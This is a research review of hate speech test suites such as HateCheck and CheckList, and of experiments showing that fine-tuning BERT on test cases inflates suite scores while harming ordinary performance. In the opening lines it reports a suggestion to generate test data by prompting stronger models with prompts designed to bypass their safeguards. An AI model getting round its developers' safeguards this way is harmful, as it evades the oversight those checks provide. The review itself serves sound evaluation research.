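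Newer models may follow instructions more closely than these two, which date from 2023 and 2024. Ng and colleagues suggest using more powerful models with prompts designed to bypass their safeguards. That might fill the gaps left by refusals, but people would still need to check that each case fits its test.

### Three labels instead of two

HateCheck labels both "I love [IDENTITY]" and "You are human garbage" as non-hateful. In *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, Kim (2025) divided HateCheck into hateful, offensive and clean text, which contains no hate, insults or swearing. Kim started from an extension by Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2025), who had added 127 cases and treated all harmless swearing and all abuse of individuals as offensive. Kim found mistakes in this scheme. For example, "Seeing you in this place makes me so angry" is not offensive,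 while some of the abuse aimed at professions is.

Kim and two thesis supervisors relabelled 254 cases, 192 of them from the original suite, and settled disagreements by majority vote. All three agreed on 72.4% of the cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62. This is much lower than HateCheck's 0.93, but these cases were the hardest to classify as offensive or clean. Of the 62 cases of abuse against unprotected groups, they labelled 50 offensive and 12 clean. Under the new labels, calling data scientists a waste of space is offensive, but saying that nothing is worse than an investment banker is clean.

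The result, HateCheck-XR, has 2,563 hateful, 379 offensive and 913 clean cases. No original case moved into or out of the hateful category. A classifier that only labels text as hateful or non-hateful would therefore get the same score on the original cases as before.

The most debatable change concerns reclaimed slurs. The 15 cases that use "queer" were relabelled clean and the other 66 offensive, even though those 66 show members of a group using the slur in a friendly way. Chance and Chang had asked members of the relevant communities to judge such language, whereas Kim's annotators were chosen for their background in linguistics. A platform that removed everything labelled offensive would remove these friendly uses.

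### How the scores moved

Kim fine-tuned RoBERTa five times on the three-label tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, which were also used to train the B-D model. Macro F1 averaged 0.76 on held-out tweets and 0.37 on HateCheck-XR. This drop measures the difference between the tweets and the test suite, not the effect of the new labels. Precision on hate rose from 0.46 to 0.74, but two-thirds of the cases in the suite are hateful, so flagging cases at random would give a precision of 0.66.

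The three labels also show how the model mislabelled hate. On the held-out tweets, it labelled 49% of the hateful tweets as offensive and 8% as clean. On HateCheck-XR, it labelled 22% of the hateful cases as offensive and 45% as clean. The table shows how its predictions varied between tests.

| Functional test | Correct label | Predicted hateful (%) | Predicted offensive (%) | Predicted clean (%) |
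|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with swearing | Hateful | 33 | 64 | 3 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 24 | 12 | 63 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 12 | 12 | 76 |
| Harmless swearing | Offensive | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | Clean | 36 | 25 | 39 |
| Harmless words that look like slurs | Clean | 26 | 70 | 4 |

A platform that sent everything the model labelled hateful or offensive to moderators would catch 97% of the hate with swearing but only about 37% of the implicit derogation. A test with two labels would mostly hide this difference, because it would count hate labelled offensive as missed, giving miss rates of 67% and 76%.

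Training with three labels did not clearly make the model better or worse at finding hate. On HateCheck-XR, a model trained with two labels had a macro F1 of 0.51. The three-label model scored 0.47 when Kim merged its offensive and clean predictions. The standard deviations across the five runs were 0.05 and 0.07, so the difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

Leaving out offensive text had a much larger effect. A test without this borderline text can make a classifier look far better than it is. A model trained only on hateful and clean tweets had a macro F1 of 0.93 on held-out tweets of those two kinds. When Kim put the offensive tweets back into the test as non-hateful examples, the score fell to 0.32, because the model labelled 81% of them hateful.

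### Control against realism

Templates are better for finding the cause of an error, because only the group name changes between versions of a sentence. In *GPT-HateCheck*, the sentences differ between groups, so lower accuracy for women could come from the word "women" or from what the sentences say about women. But those sentences can show that a classifier misses a stereotype about one group.

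Developers can use the two approaches together. HateBERT missed the question about gay relationships, but this error alone doesn't show whether the question form or the mild wording caused it. A developer could rewrite the question as a statement in one test and make its wording more hostile in another, then see which change makes HateBERT flag it.

Even with longer and more varied cases, the suites don't show how often a classifier will make mistakes on a platform, because the designers choose how many cases of each kind to include. The suites also don't test conversations, where Ng and colleagues point out that messages that seem harmless alone can be toxic together.

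A developer who trains a classifier on HateCheck needs new sentences to test it, and a language model could write them. But someone would have to check that each sentence tests the intended behaviour and has the right label.

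## Training BERT on HateCheck and testing it on what was left out

In 2022, Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned BERT on about half of HateCheck and tested it on cases left out of training. In further runs, they kept whole functionalities, protected groups or functionality classes out of the training data. BERT became more accurate on held-out functionalities and groups but not on held-out classes, and it became worse at classifying ordinary tweets.

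### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Two experiments from 2019 had already trained models on test cases. Both used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text implies another. Models that do well on ordinary test data for this task often fail challenge sets, which researchers write to target a particular weakness.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, looked for a way to tell whether such a failure comes from the model or its training data. They trained an already trained model further on a small number of challenge examples, then tested it on the original test set and new challenge examples. They distinguished three outcomes.

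| Challenge set | Original test set | Likely meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises to about the original level | Accuracy holds | The original training data lacked such examples | Added negation |
| No change | No change | The model can't learn the behaviour, even with examples | Spelling errors |
| Accuracy usually rises | Accuracy falls | The two sets conflict, for example in their label proportions or accidental cues | Comparing numbers |

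The negation set consists of ordinary examples with the words "and false is not true" added, which introduces negating words without changing what follows from what. For one of the two models tested, training on 100 of these examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the original training set, closed more than 90% of the gap between the two test sets.

On the number set, 100 examples again closed the whole gap for one model, but its accuracy on the original test set fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few sentences, and found that three simple rules could solve more than 80% of the set. For instance, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label. The model could pass by learning to give that label whenever those words appeared, but this rule then caused errors on ordinary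 text.

They also warned that if nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, the model will simply learn to predict that label. HateCheck as a whole has both labels, but eight of its eleven functionality classes have only one.

Even the first outcome is ambiguous, because the new challenge examples come from the same source as the training examples. In *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019), Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues trained BERT on sentences that compare numbers, then tested it on numbers from a different range. It generalised badly, although a test on the original range would have looked like a success. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a study of reasoning about tables, fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples improved results on the altered test sets but again worsened them on the original ones.

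### Withholding some kinds of test case

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS to detect models that use shared words to predict whether one sentence implies another. Such a model predicts that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so it wrongly predicts that "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge." BERT was 84% accurate on ordinary test data. On HANS, it was at least 95% accurate where this shortcut gives the right answer and at most 16% accurate where it doesn't.

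The researchers added 30,000 new examples, generated from the same 30 kinds of template as HANS, to the 392,702 ordinary training examples. After training on the mixture, BERT got essentially every HANS case right, and its accuracy on ordinary data rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT might only have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues retrained it, withholding six of the 30 kinds at a time. The table shows its accuracy on some of the withheld kinds, followed by averages over all 30.

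| Sentence pairs | Before (%) | After training without this kind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped, so the second sentence does not follow | 0 | 100 |
| Passive first sentence, second sentence follows | 100 | 0 |
| Passive first sentence, second sentence does not follow | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the 15 kinds on which the shortcut fails | 12 | 56 |
| Average of the 15 kinds on which the shortcut works | 98 | 73 |

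After the extra training, BERT relied less on the shortcut, even in kinds of sentence left out of that training, but it also began to reject many correct implications. For example, it had always accepted that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors." When the researchers withheld such pairs, the training data still contained passive sentences paired with statements that did not follow from them, and BERT's accuracy on the withheld pairs fell to zero. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it learned to reject every pair with a passive first sentence. When they instead withheld the passive pairs whose second sentence did not follow from the first, BERT wrongly accepted all of them. In both cases it seems to have given every passive sentence the one label that passive sentences had in its training data.

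The training also helped a little outside HANS. On another team's sentences about comparisons, which used different vocabulary, BERT's accuracy on the cases that the shortcut gets wrong rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### How the HateCheck experiment worked

Liu and colleagues had tested models only on the kinds of example they had trained on, and McCoy and colleagues had withheld some kinds but worked on a different task. Luz de Araujo and Roth brought the two ideas to hate speech. They trained BERT in three ways:

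- on labelled tweets only, using either the Davidson or the Founta collection, as Röttger and colleagues had
- on HateCheck cases only
- on tweets first and then on HateCheck cases.

A developer might try to fix an existing classifier trained on tweets by training it further on HateCheck cases. Comparing its results with those of the model trained only on tweets shows what the further training changed.

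They divided HateCheck in four ways. The simplest was a random split, with half the cases for training, a quarter for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and a quarter for testing. For the other three, they first set aside every case from one functionality, one protected group or one functionality class. They trained on a random half of the remaining cases, and divided the other half and the held-out cases equally between choosing settings and testing. They repeated this until each part of the suite had been left out once, which took 29 runs for functionalities, seven for groups and eleven for classes. For each set of runs, they pooled the predictions on held-out cases and calculated a single accuracy.

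The negation class shows how the splits differ. It contains hateful sentences such as "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter" (F14) and harmless ones such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" (F15). When the researchers left out only F15, 3,595 cases remained, and BERT trained on about 1,800 of them. About 70 of those came from F14, so every negation example in the training data was hateful. The test set contained about 66 F15 cases. A model that had learned how negation changes a sentence's meaning would pass them, but one that had learned to treat negation as a sign of hate would fail, much as BERT failed the withheld passive sentences.

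When the researchers left out the whole class, BERT trained on about 1,730 cases, none of them from F14 or F15. Anything it learned about negation had to come from its original training on general text, the tweets and the rest of the suite. The remaining cases still included some negating words, as in "I really can't stand cauliflower", which belongs to the class for abuse of unprotected targets. But BERT had no examples designed to teach it how negation changes a hateful or friendly statement.

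Leaving out a whole class is usually the stricter test, because the model isn't trained on closely related cases. For F15, though, leaving out only that functionality could be harder, because the related cases that remain all have the opposite label and could mislead the model.

BERT never trained on the held-out cases, but half of them were used to choose the training settings. This could make the held-out results slightly too good.

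### What improved and what got worse

The researchers tested whether each change was larger than chance would explain. They counted a change as significant if its p-value was 0.05 or less, meaning that there would be at most a 5% chance of a difference at least that large if the training had made no real difference. The table compares each model's performance before and after HateCheck training, measured by accuracy on HateCheck cases and macro F1 on tweets.

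| Test data | Performance after HateCheck training | p, Davidson tweets first | p, Founta tweets first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases from a random split | Higher | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Held-out functionalities | Higher | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Held-out protected groups | Higher | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Held-out functionality classes | No significant change | 0.723 | 0.174 |
| Tweets from the collection used for training | Lower | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
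| Tweets from the other collection | Lower | < 0.001 | 0.020 |

Luz de Araujo and Roth published the accuracies as bar charts without printed values, so the sizes of the changes are less exact than the p-values and the order of the results. On the random split, the models trained on HateCheck did far better than those trained only on tweets. They improved more on held-out groups than on held-out functionalities. The gap between covered and held-out cases was largest when whole classes were held out.

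On the random split, a BERT model trained only on HateCheck did about as well as the models trained on tweets and then on HateCheck, with no significant differences (p = 0.219 and 0.727). About 1,860 short sentences were therefore enough to teach BERT to do well on the suite, and training first on tens of thousands of labelled tweets did not detectably improve its score. But the HateCheck-only model did much worse on tweets than the models trained on both, so a high HateCheck score after training on HateCheck is very weak evidence of how well a model classifies real posts.

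According to the paper's abstract, performance on held-out classes decreased, but according to the results section, the decrease was not statistically significant. The training might have had no effect on unfamiliar classes, or an effect too small for this experiment to detect. The pooled test had about 1,860 cases. At any accuracy between 50% and 75%, the range of the chart's scale, the standard error is at least one percentage point, so the test could easily miss a change of one or two points.

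The pooled figure might also combine larger changes that cancel out. Training on the rest of HateCheck could help BERT recognise direct threats but make it worse at recognising counter speech, since most of the remaining sentences that combine a group name with hostile words are hateful. The paper doesn't give separate results for each class, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

The significant results also call for some caution because the researchers compared accuracies with a binomial test, which treats test cases as independent. Seven versions of one sentence are not independent, so the true p-values are probably higher than the published ones. This matters less for the large gains than it would for a borderline result.

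### The loss on ordinary tweets

Before HateCheck training, the Davidson model had a macro F1 of 69.7 on tweets from its own collection and the Founta model had 71.7, close to the scores that Röttger and colleagues had reported. Both scores fell significantly after the training. This is the third outcome that Liu and colleagues described, in which performance improves on the challenge set but drops on the original test set.

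After HateCheck training, each BERT model still did better on the tweet collection it was first trained on than on the other collection, so it had kept some of what it learned from the tweets. But the second round of training, on about 1,860 artificial sentences, had damaged what one model learned from nearly 20,000 tweets and the other from nearly 80,000.

A modest rise in false alarms would noticeably reduce macro F1 because hateful tweets are rare. The invented classifier from the start of the report caught 50 of 100 hateful posts, wrongly flagged 75 of 1,900 harmless ones and had a macro F1 of 70.6%. If it wrongly flagged 152 instead, its false alarm rate would rise only from 4% to 8%, but its macro F1 would fall to 63.8%. The same change would hardly affect the score on HateCheck, where harmless cases are in the minority.

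Two years later, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) named this kind of problem in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*. Specification overfitting occurs when a system improves on a measure of an extra requirement but gets worse at its main task or at other requirements. They reviewed 74 papers that measured such requirements. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve the scores, but only 48 papers examined how this affected other measurements. A team that trained on HateCheck and reported only HateCheck scores would have missed the loss on tweets.

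### How the errors moved

To see what had changed, Luz de Araujo and Roth looked for the tweets on which BERT had changed its prediction the most. For each tweet *s*, they calculated

Δ*p*(*s*) = *p*after(*s*) − *p*before(*s*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the annotators' label. In each collection, they picked the largest improvement and the largest deterioration among hateful tweets, and did the same among non-hateful ones. They then added one more instructive tweet from each collection. The table describes all ten and converts the results into the predicted probability that the tweet is hateful.

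| Tweet | Annotators' label | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plea for a scholarship, with spaces between the letters | Non-hateful | 1.5 | 98.6 |
| Boast about being able to shoot someone | Non-hateful | 1.8 | 99.7 |
| Insult calling two people a homophobic slur | Hateful | 97.9 | 0.2 |
| Abuse containing a misspelled slur | Hateful | 4.8 | 99.8 |
| Political jibe that mentions a "black president" | Non-hateful | 97.8 | 0.4 |
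| Nonsense words, some with digits inside them | Non-hateful | 2.3 | 99.9 |
| Complaint beginning "I hate how [SLUR]" | Hateful | 98.4 | 0.1 |
| Complaint beginning "hate when [SLUR]" | Non-hateful | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| Sexist insult to one person | Hateful | 9.2 | 93.3 |
| Statement that men are disgusting | Hateful | 21.4 | 98.4 |

The clearest case is the tweet pleading for a scholarship, whose writer put a space between almost every letter, perhaps for emphasis. BERT gave it a probability of being hateful close to 0 before HateCheck training and close to 1 afterwards.

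HateCheck's spelling tests have no harmless cases, and about half of the 173 hateful cases with spaces between letters were in the training data. During fine-tuning, a model can reduce its error on these cases by learning to recognise the hostile words despite the spaces. It can also learn to label any text with spaced letters as hateful, which is much easier, and nothing in the training data penalises that rule.

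A model that had learned from the other spelling tests that strange spelling means hate would pass F28, the test for spaced letters, even if F28 were held out of training. It would then seem to have learned something general. In this experiment, only testing on the ordinary tweets could reveal the mistake.

The boast about shooting someone fits the same explanation. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that all the threats in HateCheck target protected groups, so threatening language is always labelled hateful. The nonsense tweet may be another example, since it has digits in the middle of words, as do many of the hateful cases in F29, but the researchers don't explain this one.

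Other changes were improvements. The researchers suggest that the spelling tests helped BERT recognise the misspelled slur, and HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people may have helped it stop flagging the political jibe. But the spelling tests also seem to have taught BERT to treat unusual spelling in general as a sign of hate, so the same functional test can fix one error and cause another.

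Some changes have no obvious cause. For example, HateCheck contains many hateful sentences that insult people with slurs, but after training on them BERT missed a tweet of this kind. The table also doesn't show how common each kind of error was, because the researchers selected extreme cases.

They suggest that adding other types of test to the training data might keep the model from learning rules like the one about spaces, but they didn't try this. An invariance test, for example, could require the same prediction for a harmless sentence with and without spaces between its letters.

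### Other explanations for the results

The most obvious alternative explanation for the drop in performance on tweets is the change in label proportions. About 5% of the tweets are hateful, compared with 69% of the HateCheck cases, so the second round of training might have taught BERT to label text as hateful too often.

The training method makes this less likely. Luz de Araujo and Roth weighted errors in inverse proportion to how common each label was, so both labels had the same total influence in both rounds, and favouring the more common one gave BERT no advantage. An error on a hateful Davidson tweet counted about 16 times as much as an error on a non-hateful one, and an error on a harmless HateCheck case counted about 2.2 times as much as an error on a hateful one. The ten tweets also changed in both directions, six towards a hateful label and four away from it.

 

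Flagging more text can't fully explain the gains on HateCheck either. A model that labelled every held-out case hateful would score 68.8%, while Röttger and colleagues' two BERT models scored 63.2% and 60.2% on the suite. If training on HateCheck had mainly taught BERT to flag anything unfamiliar, its accuracy should also have risen on held-out classes, but it didn't. This inference assumes that the retrained models started from about the same scores as the originals.

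Classes with a single label better explain part of the gains. When the researchers held out one functionality from such a class, the training data still contained related cases with the same label. A model could learn that questions and opinions about a group are hateful, or that misspelled text is, and apply that rule to the held-out functionality. When they held out the whole class, the training data no longer contained these related cases, and the gain disappeared.

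Real learning within a class would produce the same pattern. A model that learns to recognise direct threats may well also recognise statements that a group should be killed. The slur, profanity and negation classes would give the most informative results, because each contains both hateful and non-hateful cases, so a rule that assigned one label to the whole class would fail. Higher accuracy on F15 after training on F14 would be good evidence that BERT had learned something about negation. But the published accuracy pools all 29 functionalities, and the three mixed classes contain only about a fifth of the cases.

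Shared templates probably explain much of the gain on held-out groups, as Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest. Wang and Song found that 421 of the 553 HateCheck templates that name a protected group are identical for all seven groups. When Luz de Araujo and Roth held out the cases about Muslims, for example, BERT almost certainly still trained on "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" with at least one of the other six groups.

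The result is still useful because it suggests that BERT did not tie what it learned to particular group names. After training, BERT also labelled the tweet about men correctly, although HateCheck has no cases about men, and the researchers take this as further evidence. But "[IDENTITY] are disgusting" is a HateCheck template, so the training data already contained similar wording about other groups. A harder test would use hate that takes a different form for a new group, such as a stereotype or a coded insult.

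Some of the loss on tweets may come from disagreements between labels. The two complaints in the table both use "hate" with a slur, and BERT flagged both before HateCheck training and neither afterwards. Annotators had labelled the first hateful and the second non-hateful, so the change counts as an error on one and a correction on the other. HateCheck's reclaimed slurs, which are all non-hateful, may have caused the change. If many tweets have labels that conflict with HateCheck's definition, a model that learns the definition will score lower on them without becoming less useful. Conflicting labels can't explain the error on the scholarship tweet, which is harmless under any definition.

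### One small model and one order of training

All these results come from BERT-base, which is small by current standards, and from one English test suite. The four language models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 already had balanced accuracies above 95% without deliberate training on HateCheck, so they had much less to gain from it. The BERT results don't show whether these models would lose as much on ordinary posts. The paper also doesn't describe any repeat runs with different random starting points, which can affect what a model learns from the same data.

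Training on artificial text can also improve a classifier. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four existing classifiers on synthetic posts raised their average F1 scores by 0.5 to 4.3 points over five runs. That experiment used different models, data and tests from the HateCheck one, so it is unclear which difference mattered, but more varied text may leave a model fewer easy rules to learn.

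The order of training may matter too. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT on tweets first and then on HateCheck, so during the second round it was not penalised for misclassifying tweets. McCoy and colleagues mixed about one artificial example with every thirteen ordinary ones, and BERT's accuracy on ordinary data did not fall.

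## Mixing test cases with ordinary data in three other language tasks

In the HateCheck experiment, BERT was trained on tweets and then on test cases, and its performance on tweets fell. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023), Luz de Araujo and Roth mixed test cases with ordinary data instead. Their experiments cover sentiment analysis, paraphrase identification (deciding whether two questions mean the same thing) and reading comprehension (finding the answer to a question in a passage), not hate speech. Mixing prevented most of the loss of performance on ordinary data. It helped less with behaviours held out of training, and in reading comprehension it did not significantly improve performance on held-out functionality classes.

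### Three tasks and three ways of training

The researchers called their method BELUGA, short for Behavioural Learning Unified Generalisation Analysis. They trained BERT models on ordinary datasets and on the test suites that Ribeiro and colleagues published with CheckList.

| Task | Ordinary training examples | Training cases from the suite | Example of a test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,000 texts from film reviews | 89,000 | Changing "Christian" to "Buddhist" in "Hannah is a Christian model" should not change the prediction |
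| Paraphrase | 363,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora | 103,000 | "Are tigers heavier than computers?" means the same as "What is heavier, computers or tigers?" |
| Reading comprehension | 87,000 questions about Wikipedia passages | 35,000 | Maria is an intern and Austin is an editor, so the answer to "Who is not an intern?" is Austin |

They added the test cases in three ways and compared each with training on ordinary data alone:

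- tests last: ordinary data first, then only test cases, as in the HateCheck experiment
- mixed: ordinary data and test cases together from the start
- ordinary, then mixed: ordinary data first, then the mixture.

As before, they held out each functionality and each functionality class in turn. They also held out each of CheckList's three test types, for example by training without any invariance tests and then testing on them.

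### A loss for each type of test

The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. A minimum functionality test has a correct label, so its loss has the same formula as for an ordinary example, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives that label.

An invariance test has no label. Luz de Araujo and Roth compared the prediction for the original text, *p*₀, with the prediction for an altered version, *p*₁:

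loss = −Σ*k* *p*₀(*k*) log *p*₁(*k*)

where *k* runs over the possible labels. For a given *p*₀, the loss is lowest when the two predictions are identical. But it also rewards confidence. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 60% for both texts, the loss is 0.67. If it gives 99% for both, the loss is 0.06, even if both texts are negative. A model can therefore make the loss very small by confidently giving every text the same label.

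For a directional expectation test, the loss is −log(1 − *e*), where *e* measures how far the prediction moved in the wrong direction. For example, putting "I used to think" before an opinion should not make the model more confident. If its confidence rises from 70% to 90%, *e* is 0.2 and the loss is 0.22. If its confidence falls, the loss is zero. The sentiment model learned little from these tests because its average confidence was already 97% and could hardly rise. The directional tests in the paraphrase suite do have labels, so the researchers trained on them as ordinary examples. For instance, if two questions match, changing the country in one of them means they no longer match.

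### The G score

BELUGA combines ordinary performance and test suite performance in one score, the harmonic mean of the two:

*G* = 2*st* / (*s* + *t*)

Here *s* is the score on ordinary held-out data and *t* is the average pass rate over all functional tests. The researchers calculated *G* separately for covered functionalities, held-out functionalities, held-out classes and held-out test types.

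A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. After training on tests last, the reading comprehension model gave exactly the right answer to only 3.82% of ordinary questions, down from 84.58%. Its *G* for covered functionalities was 7.33. Solving the formula for the pass rate gives

*t* = *Gs* / (2*s* − *G*) = (7.33 × 3.82) / (7.64 − 7.33) ≈ 90%

Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 86% to 95%. Even at the low end, the model passed most of the tests but had become useless for its actual task. A plain average of 3.82 and 90 would be 47, which would make the model look mediocre rather than useless.

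*G* can still hide a trade-off. Training the sentiment model on tests last raised *G* for held-out classes from 72.9 to 81.0, but it also raised the error rate on ordinary film reviews from 8.3% to 17.7%. A developer would need both numbers to decide whether that was an improvement.

### What mixing protected

The same calculation gives approximate pass rates for every kind of held-out test. The table shows them for standard fine-tuning, without the special methods described below.

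| Training | Ordinary score (%) | Covered functionalities (%) | Held-out functionalities (%) | Held-out classes (%) | Held-out test types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment:** ordinary data only | 91.7 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Tests last | 82.3 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 55 |
| Mixed | 91.3 | 97 | 91 | 71 | 59 |
| Ordinary, then mixed | 90.8 | 97 | 89 | 72 | 60 |
| **Paraphrase:** ordinary data only | 91.3 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
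| Tests last | 89.4 | 98 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Mixed | 91.9 | 96 | 68 | 60 | 64 |
| Ordinary, then mixed | 91.8 | 97 | 70 | 65 | 64 |
| **Reading comprehension:** ordinary data only | 84.6 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Tests last | 3.8 | 90 | 45 | 34 | 24 |
| Mixed | 85.5 | 98 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| Ordinary, then mixed | 83.4 | 97 | 58 | 51 | 51 |

Mixing test cases with ordinary data kept performance on ordinary data within about one point of the baseline and raised pass rates on covered functionalities to at least 96%. Because the training data still included ordinary examples, the model was penalised whenever a rule it learned from the tests gave wrong answers on those examples.

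Luz de Araujo and Roth tried each way of training with eight methods, including standard fine-tuning. Across all eight methods and the three tasks, the average score on ordinary data was 67.5 when the test cases came last, 76.3 when they were mixed in from the start, and 88.0 when training on ordinary data was followed by training on the mixture. Training on ordinary data alone scored 89.2. The average for mixing from the start is misleadingly low because four of the methods worked badly with it. The other four averaged 89.3.

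Results on held-out behaviours depended on the task. Each task had 24 settings, which combined three ways of training with eight methods. For held-out classes, *G* was significantly above the baseline in 20 settings for sentiment, seven for paraphrase and none for reading comprehension. The best gains were 12.8, 2.2 and 0.5 points, respectively. Held-out functionalities were easier, with significant gains in 22 settings for sentiment and a third of the settings for reading comprehension.

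Some of the large gains for sentiment on held-out classes may come from learning the neutral label and seeing sentences about airlines, rather than from learning behaviours that transfer. The film reviews are labelled only positive or negative, but many of the test cases are neutral, such as "The company is Australian." Ribeiro and colleagues had found that BERT failed 94.6% of short neutral sentences like this one. Training on almost any part of the suite would show the model that some texts are neutral, which would help with neutral cases in held-out classes too. The suite also contains many sentences about airlines, which film reviews rarely mention.

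### Lookalike tests with opposite labels

Training on related cases can make a model worse at a held-out functionality, which Luz de Araujo and Roth call negative transfer. The paraphrase suite has two functionalities with nearly identical templates. The order of the names doesn't matter in one, so "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but it does matter in the other, so "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not duplicates.

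When the researchers held out the questions about lying, the model still trained on the questions about dating. From these it could learn that any two questions with swapped names are duplicates, a rule that fits every training case of this form but fails on every held-out one. When they held out the whole class, the model had no such examples to mislead it and did better on these tests.

The questions about lying were labelled as duplicates in the published suite, apparently by mistake, and the researchers corrected the labels before training. A wrong label in a test only distorts the score, but a model trained on it learns the wrong behaviour.

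Training on related cases can also help. In reading comprehension, many models improved on held-out questions about possessive pronouns after training on the rest of the class, which covers personal pronouns and the words "former" and "latter". They improved much less often when the whole class was left out of training.

### Passing by always giving the same answer

The reading comprehension model that answered 3.82% of ordinary questions correctly had learned what the researchers call a degenerate solution. Some of the models whose final training stage used test cases answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. An invariance test can require the answer to stay the same when a typing error is added to the question, and an empty answer meets that requirement.

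These models gave empty answers only on invariance tests and ordinary questions. They were nearly perfect on minimum functionality tests, which have correct answers. This is probably because the two groups of tests look different. The invariance tests are altered versions of ordinary questions about Wikipedia, while the minimum functionality tests are short templated sentences about people such as Maria and Austin. A model can learn to answer the templated questions properly and give an empty answer to anything that resembles Wikipedia.

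How the researchers chose the training settings may have made this more likely. They picked the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data that worked best on test cases set aside for this purpose. An empty answer does well on many of those cases, so this method did not rule out a model that had collapsed on ordinary questions.

A sentiment model showed the same problem when the researchers trained it on tests last and left out the minimum functionality tests. It learned to give nearly every text from the same source the same label. It labelled 95.2% of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47.3% were, so its accuracy on them was at most about 52%. It labelled only 0.3% of the minimum functionality tests negative, although 43.4% were. The paraphrase model did not learn one label per source, probably because its directional tests have labels.

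### Methods meant to improve generalisation

Besides standard fine-tuning, Luz de Araujo and Roth tried seven methods that might stop a model from learning narrow rules. Regularisation methods limit how closely a model can fit its training data. Domain generalisation methods divide the data into groups, here one for each functionality, and favour patterns that hold in all of them. The table shows the average of all *G* scores, including those for covered functionalities. The baseline is 71.7.

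| Method | What it does | Tests last | Mixed | Ordinary, then mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | Updates all the weights | 56.2 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| L2 penalty | Penalises large weights | 53.2 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network during training, here three times as many as usual | 54.7 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Linear probing | Updates only the final layer | 72.6 | 48.1 | 72.7 |
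| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | Updates the final layer first, then all the weights | 54.6 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Looks for links between text and label that hold in every group | 74.9 | 45.8 | 76.3 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | Reduces the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss | 52.6 | 71.0 | 76.9 |
| Fish | Favours weight changes that help several groups at once | 78.4 | 71.8 | 78.9 |

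When the model trained on the tests last, its reading comprehension score stayed at 83% or more with linear probing, invariant risk minimisation and Fish, but fell below 4% with every other method. Linear probing prevents damage by leaving most of the network unchanged, but this also meant that the model learned less from the tests.

When test cases were mixed with ordinary data, the domain generalisation methods did worse than standard fine-tuning. They treated all the ordinary data as a single group alongside up to 54 others, so the model probably trained on too little of it. Linear probing failed on the mixture because it had to learn the whole task by training only the final layer.

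Among models trained on ordinary data and then on the mixture, those using dropout had the best average score, but they beat standard fine-tuning by only 0.4 points. The researchers took each method's settings from earlier work without tuning them, so better settings might produce larger gains. In these results, keeping ordinary data in training mattered far more than the choice of method.

In *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, Malon, Li and Kruus (2022) used a more selective mixture, fine-tuning models on a few failed test cases and a few ordinary examples that the models had started to get wrong. This was much faster than retraining on the full dataset, and it preserved accuracy on the original data in more of their tests than any other fast method. The differences in accuracy were small, partly because models learn templated test cases so easily, and the researchers called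 for test suites written without templates.

Although they found that mixing helps, Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with current methods. Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 papers and found that 59 made no recommendation about how to use such test results during development. They also argue that the EU's AI Act implicitly assumes that changing a system to meet a technical specification won't harm its overall performance. The collapse in reading comprehension shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

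### What may carry over to hate speech

Mixing would probably reduce the loss on ordinary tweets, because the HateCheck experiment used the same kind of model and caused the same kind of damage. McCoy and colleagues also avoided a loss by mixing. But mixing can only correct a false rule if the ordinary data contains examples that contradict it. BERT would keep its rule that spaced-out letters mean hate if the mixed-in tweets contained almost no harmless text with spaced letters. Adding harmless versions of the spelling tests would be a more direct fix.

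A stable score on held-out tweets would not prove that a classifier still works on other datasets, since *xList-Hate* (2026) found that several fine-tuned hate speech models did noticeably worse on them.

Negative transfer may be even harder to avoid in HateCheck than in the paraphrase suite, because Röttger and colleagues often put a harmless case and its hateful counterpart in different classes. Holding out all the counter speech, for example, still leaves sentences such as "[IDENTITY] are scum" in the training data.

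A model trained on HateCheck alone is less likely to collapse into giving a single answer, because all of HateCheck's cases have labels. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggested adding invariance tests. If developers did this without also training on labelled examples of hateful and harmless text, collapse would become a risk.

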